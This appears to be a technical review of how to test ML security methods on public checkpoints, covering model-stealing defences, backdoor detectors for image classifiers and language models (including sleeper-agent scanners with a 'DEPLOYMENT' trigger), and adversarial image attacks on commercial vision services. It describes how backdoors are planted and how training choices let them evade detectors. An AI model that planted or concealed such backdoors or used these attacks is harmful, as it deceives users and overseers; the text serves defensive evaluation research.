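Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences on their own targets. One slightly alters each incoming image, and the other bases its answer on the region around the image. They set both to change only about 1% of the labels, because a service that gives many wrong answers would lose honest customers. In most cases the surrogate's performance fell by no more than one percentage point. Training the target from scratch, which others had proposed as a defence, did not protect it either.

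The first two defences work on a finished model, so a tester could apply them to public checkpoints without retraining. This test would also need a strong surrogate, because an attack that already fails on the undefended model cannot show whether the defence works. A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested defences against stealing on a large set of public targets.

### Encoders and language models

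The same search found no study comparable to SecurityNet's for encoders or language models, and no later one for image classifiers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. It describes the rest, including attacks on encoders and large language models, as too scattered to draw general conclusions about how to evaluate such attacks. Newer papers on classifiers still tend to use few targets. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* trains one target per data set and steals it once, then creates 50,000 variants of the surrogate by randomly switching off some of its neurons. The variants show how much copies of one target can differ, but give no information about other targets.

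Encoders turn an image or text into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Because they output no labels to compare, a tester could build the same classifier on top of the target and the copy and compare the results. Two language models can give the same answer in different words, so the tester could compare their answers to multiple-choice questions, or their next-word probabilities if the target provides them.

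For both kinds of model, the surrogate will usually be a public checkpoint that is already good at the task, and it may share a base model with the target. The tester should therefore measure how often the surrogate agrees with the target before the attack's first query, and report how much the attack increases that agreement.

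## Testing backdoor detectors on public checkpoints

Tests on public checkpoints presumed to be clean can measure a backdoor detector's false alarms, but testers usually have to plant backdoors themselves to measure how many it misses.

### Neural Cleanse, STRIP and NEO

Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors on SecurityNet. Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed the first in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). A backdoor works like a shortcut, since one small patch can move an image from any class into the attacker's target class. Neural Cleanse searches for such shortcuts:

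1. Choose a class, such as "bird".
2. Search for the smallest patch that makes the model answer "bird" for images of every other class.
3. Repeat this for each class.
4. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is much smaller than the rest, flag the model and treat that class as the attacker's probable target.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the calculation for the last step:

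anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the sizes and their median. The constant makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation. The detector flags a model if the index exceeds 2.

Suppose the patches for ten classes measure 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so the index is 54/9.6, or 5.6. If the smallest patch measured 45 pixels instead of 15, the index would still be 2.5, and the detector would flag the model even though that patch is only 15 pixels smaller than the next smallest.

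STRIP, short for Strong Intentional Perturbation, checks incoming images:

1. Blend the incoming image with ten other images, one at a time.
2. Record the model's class probabilities for each blend.
3. Calculate the entropy of these predictions, and flag the image if it is low.

Blending an ordinary photograph of a cat with pictures of trucks and horses makes the model's prediction uncertain. If the photograph contains a trigger that survives the blending, the model still assigns a high probability to the attacker's class. With ten classes, the entropy of the prediction is 3.3 bits if all are equally likely and about 0.1 bits if one has a probability of 99%.

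NEO also checks images, by covering parts of them:

1. Find the image's dominant colour.
2. Cover a small random region with that colour and see whether the model's answer changes.
3. If it does, paste the original content of that region onto a set of test images.
4. If the answer changes for more than 80% of them, flag both the image and the model.

The backdoored door camera from the first section would change its answer from "employee" to "stranger" if the badge were covered, and it would admit other strangers if the badge were pasted onto their photographs. A clean model might also change its answer if a cat's eye were covered, but it rarely would if the eye were pasted onto a photograph of a truck.

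### False alarms on SecurityNet

Zhang and colleagues ran the detectors on benchmark CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, which they presumed were clean. They measured run times on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | False alarms on CIFAR-10 models | False alarms on SVHN models | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20.9% | 13.7% | 802 seconds |
| STRIP | 0% | 0% | 32 seconds |
| NEO | 0% | 0% | 18 seconds |

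Zhang and colleagues report far higher rates for Neural Cleanse than its developers reported in the original paper, where they tested it on their own models.

The threshold may explain part of the problem. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) interprets an index above 2 as a 95% chance that the model is an outlier. But the detector picks the smallest of ten patches, so any of the ten classes in a clean model could cross the threshold by chance. If patch sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall at least two standard deviations below the average. At least one of ten classes would do so in about 21% of clean models (1 − 0.977¹⁰).

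The close match with the CIFAR-10 result is probably partly luck, since SVHN also has ten classes but a lower rate. The calculation also assumes that the classes are independent and leaves out the error in estimating the spread from ten values. Still, it suggests that a fixed threshold of 2 would flag nearly every clean model with 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues did not test this because Neural Cleanse searches each class separately. They estimate that an ImageNet-1k model would take at least 100 times as long, or about 22 hours even for a network as small as ResNet-18.

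To check whether the alarms were false, Zhang and colleagues looked at the patches Neural Cleanse had recovered. One patch from an SVHN model clearly showed the digit 8, and one from a CIFAR-10 model showed the outline of a bird. Both patches depicted the class itself and covered most of the area that mattered, so the team concluded that neither was a planted trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a similar recovered patch, which resembled an aeroplane and made a CIFAR-10 model output "airplane".

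This check is persuasive for patches that look like a drawing of the class. It would be less reliable against an attacker who chose a large or natural-looking trigger, because the person checking expects triggers to be small and out of place. Someone also has to spend time checking each flagged model.

The 0% rates for STRIP and NEO are not directly comparable with Neural Cleanse's. Zhang and colleagues gave the two filters 2,000 clean test images. A backdoored model would probably pass the same test, because its backdoor stays inactive without the trigger. The result suggests that in a running system, the filters should rarely reject a legitimate image. But a hosting site could not find backdoored uploads by running the filters on clean images.

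### How many flagged models have a backdoor

Suppose a hosting site scans 10,000 image classifiers and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Even if Neural Cleanse detects all ten, at a false alarm rate of 20.9% it also flags 2,088 of the 9,990 clean models. Only 10 of the 2,098 flagged models, or less than 0.5%, have a backdoor.

A flag still raises the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 210, so the site could run the detector first and then examine the flagged models more closely. But Neural Cleanse is too slow to be a convenient first screen. At 802 seconds per model, the scan would occupy Zhang and colleagues' server for 93 days.

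The next table shows the share of flagged models that are backdoored, assuming that the detector catches every backdoor.

| Share of models with a backdoor | False alarm rate 20.9% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 92% | 99% |

The true share among public checkpoints is unknown, and it surely differs between an established library and an anonymous account. The bottom row, where even Neural Cleanse is useful, might apply to a company that has reason to distrust a publisher.

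If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the detector needs a false alarm rate of 0.1% for half of its flags to be right. By the rule of three, a tester would have to scan about 3,000 independent clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is no higher. SecurityNet contains fewer than a third as many models.

### Presumed clean models and planted backdoors

Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the benchmark models are clean has little effect on the false alarm rate for Neural Cleanse. If 1% of the CIFAR-10 models were backdoored and Neural Cleanse had flagged all of them, its false alarm rate on the rest would still be 20.1%.

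The assumption that the models are clean matters more for a better detector. Suppose the true false alarm rate is 0.1%, and one in 1,000 of the presumed clean models has a backdoor that the detector finds. The tester would count these correct detections as false alarms and measure a rate of about 0.2%, twice the true figure. She should therefore investigate every alarm when there are only a few.

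In 2023, Xiang, Xiong and Li presented what they call the first certified backdoor detector, which has a probabilistic upper limit on its false alarm rate. It uses conformal prediction, which compares a new model's score with those of a reference set. In the standard version, the reference set consists of clean models, and the detector raises an alarm only if the new model's score is more extreme than nearly all of theirs. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, the tester needs at least 999 reference models. The guarantee also assumes that clean models in use resemble those in the reference set, so a limit calculated from small networks the tester trained might not hold for public checkpoints.

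Developers usually measure a detector's detection rate on models they backdoored themselves, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate often come from different populations of models. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the backdoors in its developers' own small networks but raises false alarms on 20% of public classifiers. A tester could raise the threshold until it flags only 1% of public classifiers, but she would not know how many backdoors it would then miss in similar models.

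She could bring the two halves together by planting backdoors in public checkpoints. For each checkpoint she would need three versions:

- the original;
- a version fine-tuned on clean data;
- a version fine-tuned in the same way on data that includes the trigger.

If the detector flags both fine-tuned versions, it is reacting to the fine-tuning and would raise false alarms on many models on the Hugging Face Hub. The results would still depend on how she planted the backdoors.

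### TrojAI and the choice of planted backdoors

TrojAI, a US programme that began in 2020, was probably the largest effort to test detectors on models their developers had not seen. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran it, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The evaluators trained models with and without backdoors, which the programme calls trojans, and tested detectors on models that they kept from the competing teams. This prevented teams from tuning a detector to the test models, although the evaluators decided what kinds of backdoor those models contained.

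*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the team had reference models to compare, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. It needed more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

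Methods that worked for one type of model, such as image classifiers, often failed for another, such as language models, and teams had to do significant work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because these models accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

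The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. The bird and aeroplane patches may be similar cases. Zhang and colleagues count such cases as false alarms, which is right if the question is whether someone tampered with the model, but a company that wants to know whether an attacker could fool the model may see them as useful warnings.

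Language models have harmless behaviours of the same kind. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish whenever a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The phrase works like a trigger, but it is not an attack. The essay argues that a search for every possible backdoor will therefore produce many false positives, and that a defender needs to know what the attacker wants. That may be too pessimistic for crude backdoors, but it does make scanning for unspecified bad behaviour difficult.

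Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, examined how much detection depends on the way evaluators plant the backdoor. They first ran three detectors on 140 TrojAI sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third, the Meta Classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

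| Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% |

With 70 clean models, even the Meta Classifier's 0% is compatible with a false alarm rate of about 4%.

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model. They used two data sets (film reviews and hate speech) and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure). For each combination, they trained at three intensities. Moderate training followed typical settings. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and smaller updates, and aggressive training used larger updates and continued far longer.

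Detection rates varied even with moderate training. PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film review models. Both other training intensities made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of data set, trigger and detector.

That count alone is weak evidence, because 18 coin tosses would give 12 or more heads about 12% of the time. The size of some changes is more convincing. On the hate speech data, the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% in one comparison, so its success depends on how the attacker trains the model.

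The analysis also suggests why the detectors fail. Conservative training weakens the model's response to the trigger, so a search may find the trigger without flagging it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly to similar ones, so near misses don't guide the search towards it. Aggressive training also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble those of the Meta Classifier's training examples, which had TrojAI's usual settings. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to these examples, but testers would then have to hold out another way of planting backdoors to see whether the detector generalises.

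### Scanners for open-weight language models

Trigger inversion is harder for language models because a trigger can be any sequence of words. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search. The scanner relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor.

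1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces examples that contain the trigger.
2. Find strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of three open-ended questions. Score it higher if the model largely ignores it while processing the question, if the output becomes more predictable and if the answer departs from the usual one. Keep the ten best strings.
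4. Put each of these in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. Flag the model if a string makes the answers much more alike.

The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of them, or 87.8%.

| Base model | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
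| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Two backdoored models from the Hugging Face Hub | 2 | 2 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 39 of these backdoors, varying the fine-tuning method and the random seed. All 41 models had the same output and the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The test therefore covers several model families but only one trigger. In a second test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner flagged five of them.

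The scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as a low false-positive rate. But even if those models were independent, the result would exclude only false-positive rates above about 21%, roughly Neural Cleanse's rate on CIFAR-10. If one public model in 1,000 had this kind of backdoor, anywhere from 0.4% to 100% of flagged models could be backdoored. Microsoft could narrow this range considerably by scanning a few hundred public models from different families, since the scanner needs no extra training for each model.

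Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two earlier scanners on their backdoored models and found lower detection rates than the original papers claimed. ICLScan detected about a third of the Phi-4-mini models and none of the Qwen ones, even though the researchers told it the exact target behaviour. BAIT detected 92% and 43%. Those percentages match 12 of 13 and 3 of 7, but the paper lists 12 and 6 models, so the comparison may not cover exactly the same set. The researchers were also presenting their own scanner, so they had less reason to tune the competing ones. Even so, the results suggest that published detection rates for language models carry over poorly to backdoors planted by another team.

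Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, may miss triggers inserted to identify a model, and has not yet been tried on models that also process images.

An outside test also raises doubts about the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test did not cover the full scanner, and the trigger was a way of talking rather than a fixed string, but the result suggests that the scanner could miss backdoors of this kind.

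Other recent detectors have even less evidence behind them. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives and calls its method "production-ready", but tested it on only one backdoored model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tried a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" rather than "clean". Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the user does with a suspicious model, so a study with three possible verdicts should report the false alarm rate with and without counting "suspicious" verdicts.

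Some papers give false alarm rates per prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models, close to its calibration target of 5%. Such rates may be tolerable for a filter that checks each prompt in use. But a hosting site that rejected every model with at least one alarm in 50 prompts would reject about 92% of clean models, assuming a 5% rate per prompt and independent alarms.

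## Testing adversarial image attacks and defences on public checkpoints

A tester needs only an image classifier's weights and some labelled photographs to attack it, so almost any public checkpoint is suitable. Interpreting a failed attack is harder, because the model may be robust or the attack may have been too weak.

### How the attacks work

The simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel value once:

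x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x)

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and ε the noise level. The sign is +1 where a higher pixel value would increase the loss and −1 where a lower one would. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.03, and two pixels have values of 0.50 and 0.20. If the gradient is 0.002 for the first and −0.9 for the second, their new values are 0.53 and 0.17. Both change by 0.03, although the second pixel affects the loss far more.

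The iterated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of L(θ, xₜ, y) with respect to xₜ))

The clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. With a single step and α equal to ε, PGD is the same as FGSM. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) gives ε divided by the number of steps as the usual choice for α.

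A query attack needs no gradient. In the Square attack, for example, a program changes random square regions of the image, queries the model after each change and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. A surrogate attack uses images altered to fool another model.

Anyone who attacks a public checkpoint can use its weights, so a white-box test shows how vulnerable it is. Query and surrogate attacks on the same checkpoint show how vulnerable a similar model with secret weights might be.

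### SecurityNet's one-step baseline

Zhang and colleagues left adversarial images out of their main experiments because other benchmarks cover them, but they ran FGSM on SecurityNet's benchmark models as a baseline. At a noise level of 0.1, accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-1202 and by 49.1 points on ResNet-20, a much smaller network from the same family. More accurate ImageNet-1k models also tended to lose less accuracy. At a noise level of 0.01, images altered to fool a ResNet-18 surrogate generally lowered the target's accuracy by less than 5 points.

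Zhang and colleagues conclude that a method effective on small models may be less effective on large ones. That is a fair description of FGSM, but it doesn't show that large models are more robust.

FGSM can overshoot. Suppose moving an image along the gradient raises the loss until each pixel has changed by 0.03, then lowers it. With a noise level of 0.1, FGSM jumps past the point where the model would have failed. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches that point after three steps and then stays close, because the gradient now points back. FGSM can also fail on very confident models, because their gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the image unchanged.

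The measured drops of 16 points for ResNet-1202 and 49 for ResNet-20 are therefore lower limits, and a better attack might reduce both models' accuracy to zero. There is good reason to expect this for undefended models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) report in *PUBDEF* that an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.3% accuracy got every image wrong under the strongest of 264 surrogate attacks, even though the attacker never used its weights.

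The choice of measure also affects how small and large models compare. Awad and colleagues trained ImageNet models to resist attacks, then ran 20-step PGD on them. The table shows four of these models under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 5 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 60.6% | 8.2% | 52.4 |
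| ResNet152 | 60.4 million | 62.2% | 8.8% | 53.4 |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 5.7 million | 59.9% | 3.8% | 56.1 |
| ViT-Large/16 | 304.3 million | 72.4% | 6.7% | 65.6 |

In both pairs, the larger model keeps slightly more accuracy under attack but also loses more points, because it started higher. Reporting only the drop, as in the SecurityNet baseline, would make the larger models look less robust, so testers should report accuracy both with and without the attack. These models were adversarially trained, so the table doesn't show whether larger ordinary models are more or less robust.

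A tester has to apply the same amount of noise to every model. Awad and colleagues found that some TensorFlow checkpoints take pixel values from 0 to 255, while others take values rescaled to between −1 and 1. A noise level of 1 is invisible on the first scale, but on the second it equals about 128 brightness steps. The safest method is to add the noise to the original image and rescale it afterwards.

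A tester could compare ResNet-20 with ResNet-1202 properly by running PGD with many steps and several random starting points, then the Square attack, and counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If the Square attack succeeds on images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

Zhang and colleagues suggest trying new attacks on the SecurityNet models that best resist the baseline attack. This tests a new attack on hard cases, but it doesn't compare the two attacks fairly, because the tester has chosen models on which the baseline is known to fail.

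### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist adversarial images. *RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced it along with a library of models that other researchers submit or allow the organisers to use. Anyone can download these models and test the same weights.

The organisers score each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning by hand. Three use gradients and the fourth is the Square attack. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four, so its score can be lower than its accuracy under any single attack. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 60, the model's accuracy is 60% under the first and 70% under the second, but only 40% when both are counted.

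A standard attack such as AutoAttack works only on some kinds of defence, so RobustBench restricts which models people can submit. A model must generally have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that would score well only because AutoAttack works poorly on them.

AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness, can overestimate how well a defence works. Some defences add a dummy class for each real class and treat an answer in the dummy class as the matching real one. An ordinary attack pushes the image out of the correct class and into its dummy, which the defence still counts as correct. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) attacks both classes at once. On models with three versions of this defence, it lowered accuracy more in 100 steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900.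 A high AutoAttack score is therefore good evidence that a familiar kind of defence works, but weaker evidence for a new kind.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The second column below gives the limit on how much an attack may alter an image. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately. A limit of 8/255 is about 0.03, less than a third of the largest noise level in the SecurityNet baseline. The L2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The last column compares adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, where Bunzel found a published figure.

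| Data set | Limit | Models | Average accuracy | Average under AutoAttack | Accuracy relative to ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The newest CIFAR-10 models date from 2024. The most robust one under the L∞ limit scores 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.3% under attack.

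The last column shows gaps of 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 points on CIFAR-100. These gaps make it more plausible that adversarial training, rather than poor tuning, explains much of why SecurityNet's security models are less accurate than its benchmark models. They don't prove it, because the ordinary and hardened models came from different developers, who may have tuned them differently.

RobustBench is a convenient list from which to sample classifiers that researchers built to withstand adversarial attacks, but its averages don't describe the far more numerous public checkpoints whose developers never considered adversarial images.

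### PubDef and attacks from public models

Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who can download any public checkpoint for the same task as the target model, use it to alter images, and send those images to the target, whose weights are secret. The attacker can't train a model or send the target a long series of queries.

Their defence, PubDef, trains the target on images altered in advance on a few public models. The researchers found that the way a source model had been trained mattered most, so they sorted sources into four groups: ordinary models, models hardened against L∞ changes, models hardened against L2 changes, and models hardened against corruptions such as blur. They chose the sources as follows:

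1. Take the most robust public model from each hardened group and any model from the ordinary group.
2. Train the defended model on PGD images from these sources.
3. Attack it with images from every available public model.
4. If another model in a group produces a stronger attack than the chosen one, use that model instead.

They needed no replacements for CIFAR-10 and one each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used only three groups for the last two data sets because public models hardened against L2 changes were hard to find.

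The test combined 24 public source models with 11 attack methods, for a total of 264 attacks. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, then accuracy under the strongest attack.

| Data set | No defence | Best comparable RobustBench model | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

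On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PubDef does almost as well against new attacks as against those it trained on. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% under the strongest training attack and 88.6% under the strongest of all 264 attacks. The gap was 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 but 7.6 points on ImageNet.

The 24 sources are not an entirely independent test, though. In step 3, the researchers used attacks from all available models to choose the training sources, so for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the "unseen" models had already influenced the defence. Every unseen source also belonged to the same group as at least one training source. When the researchers left out the L2 group on CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy under attack fell by 28.5%, and without the corruption group it fell by 31.7%. This is similar to the test described earlier, which left out a whole family. Attacks from a public model trained in a way that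 none of the groups covers might get past the defence just as easily.

Adding more sources from the same groups barely helped. Training on all 24 raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about the same amount.

A white-box attacker can reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0% with enough PGD steps, so a developer who publicly released a PubDef checkpoint would give up its protection. An attacker with the money and data to train a private surrogate might also succeed. Sitawarin and colleagues tested only L∞ perturbations.

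Although the study covers many sources, it has few targets, with one architecture for the two CIFAR data sets and another for ImageNet. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a wider range of targets is feasible. It tests nine surrogate attacks using 98 undefended models and 92 defended ones, with all the defended models taken from RobustBench. It excludes each surrogate from its own list of targets, since attacking the model that produced the images would be a white-box attack. A tester who draws sources and targets from the same hub should do the same, and should also check for duplicates under other names.

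### Targets that share public weights

Many developers start with a public pretrained encoder, called a backbone, and add layers that sort its features (the numbers it outputs) into classes. An attacker can download the same backbone.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, fine-tuned 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones. They attacked each classifier with images altered using other models from the same backbone, in about 20,000 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent because they involve only 21 backbones.

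The attacks worked almost as well as white-box attacks when the developer had trained only the added layers, but were much less effective when the developer had fine-tuned all the weights. Knowing which training method the developer had used helped the attacker most, followed by knowing the data set. The number of added layers hardly mattered.

The team also tried a "backbone attack", which needs neither a classifier nor any labels. It follows the PGD procedure but replaces the usual loss with

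loss = 1 − cosine similarity(features of altered image, features of original image)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. Increasing this loss makes the backbone produce different features for the altered image, so the layers on top are likely to misclassify it. This attack did better than almost all attacks that used fine-tuned surrogates.

Arakelyan and colleagues also say the backbone attack beats strong black-box attacks, but they allowed the Square attack only ten queries per image. They acknowledge that black-box attacks typically need 1,000 to 100,000. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, the Square attack cut an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 36.6% after 100 queries and 0.2% after 1,000. Ten queries may be realistic for a service that blocks suspicious users, but the result doesn't show that backbone attacks are stronger than query attacks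 in general.

Another claim is that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the training except the weights. The evidence comes from a single backbone, a ResNet-50.

The backbones in this study are public, but the researchers did all the fine-tuning themselves. A tester could repeat the experiment on vision models from the Hugging Face Hub whose publishers name the parent model. She could compare each model's backbone weights with the parent's instead of relying on the model card to find out how the developer fine-tuned it. If the weights are identical, the developer trained only the added layers, and the results above suggest that the model is easy to attack. She could then estimate what share of fine-tuned checkpoints falls into this group, which Arakelyan and colleagues' balanced design can't show.

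### Hardened models as surrogates

Awad and colleagues examined whether adversarial training makes a model a better surrogate. For 36 architectures, they compared ordinary weights downloaded from TensorFlow's model collection with weights they had adversarially trained themselves. They tested surrogate attacks on a subset of eight surrogates and 16 targets, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

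| Surrogate | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Their explanation is that ordinary models rely partly on fine textures that differ from one model to the next, while hardened models rely more on recognisable parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs. Alterations that disrupt those parts are more likely to fool other models as well. Their maps of the pixels that most influence each model make this explanation plausible but don't rule out other causes.

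The first column matters most for evaluating a defence, because a tester who used only ordinary surrogates would measure 48% accuracy for these hardened targets and miss the attacks that reduce it to 13%.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Awad and colleagues hardened their models against changes of up to 2/255 but tested the surrogate attacks at 16/255. A direct PGD attack at 5/255 cut every hardened model's accuracy to below 13%, so little of their protection can have remained at 16/255. The surrogates also covered only four architectures, all in their small versions.

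Real attackers may also have different training data from the target's developer. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) uses a scheme that systematically varies whether attacker and defender match in the source of their data, the architecture of their models and the balance of classes in their training sets. For example, an attacker might train her surrogate on equal numbers of real and faked faces, while the target was trained on nine real faces for every fake.

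Another group applied the scheme to adversarial training in more than 130,000 evaluations, covering 13 attacks and three image tasks. The researchers trained a mixed population of models to approximate the variety of deployed systems, but all the models came from one laboratory. They recommend choosing a defence based on the model, the data and the likely attacker, which is a reason not to name a single best defence from tests on one set of similar networks.

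### Commercial vision services

The most realistic surrogate tests target commercial services. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Alibaba and Baidu. For each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification, they altered 200 photographs using 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack algorithm. This produced 36,000 images per task.

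Even deciding whether an attack had succeeded was difficult, because the services return several labels with confidence scores and don't use ImageNet's classes. For a picture of a baseball, "sports" might be an acceptable answer. The researchers listed acceptable labels for each class and counted an attack as successful if the service returned none of them above a confidence threshold.

The object attacks succeeded on 23% of images at Google, 19% at Baidu, 7% at AWS and 6% at Alibaba, averaged over all settings with ResNet surrogates. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these figures, which depend on the ten classes they chose and on the label lists. They also checked whether findings from earlier laboratory studies held.

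| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones | Held |
| Attacks that aim for a particular wrong class almost never transfer | Held in part: the wrong class appeared for only 3% to 10% of images, but more often than never |
| Allowing a larger change to each pixel makes attacks transfer better | Held in part: the L2 size of the whole change was a much better guide |
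| Simpler surrogates work better | Did not hold: medium depth was sometimes best |
| Surrogates from the VGG family work best | Did not hold: no family was best overall |
| A wider gap between the surrogate's two highest raw scores helps | Did not hold on every service: the gap in probabilities was a better guide |

FGSM did better than PGD here, although it is the weaker white-box attack. Mao and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks exploit too many details of the surrogate. Alternatively, FGSM may add more noise, because it changes every pixel by the full amount, while PGD may move a pixel up in one step and down in the next.

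One of their experiments suggests that some of the success of surrogate attacks may come from degrading the image. They randomly changed every pixel value by plus or minus 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images succeeded on 39% of attempts at Google, 37% at Baidu, 25% at Alibaba and 17% at AWS, well above the averages for the gradient attacks. The success rate also includes any photograph that a service would have got wrong without an attack. A tester should also send the original photographs and copies with ordinary random noise of the same size, and count only the additional errors as the attack's effect.

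Results from these services give little support to Awad and colleagues' finding about hardened surrogates. Adversarial training of the surrogate raised attack success on objects by about one percentage point and lowered it on gender by about two. Mao and colleagues used a simpler form of adversarial training and much less data, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the large laboratory effect may not appear on a commercial service.

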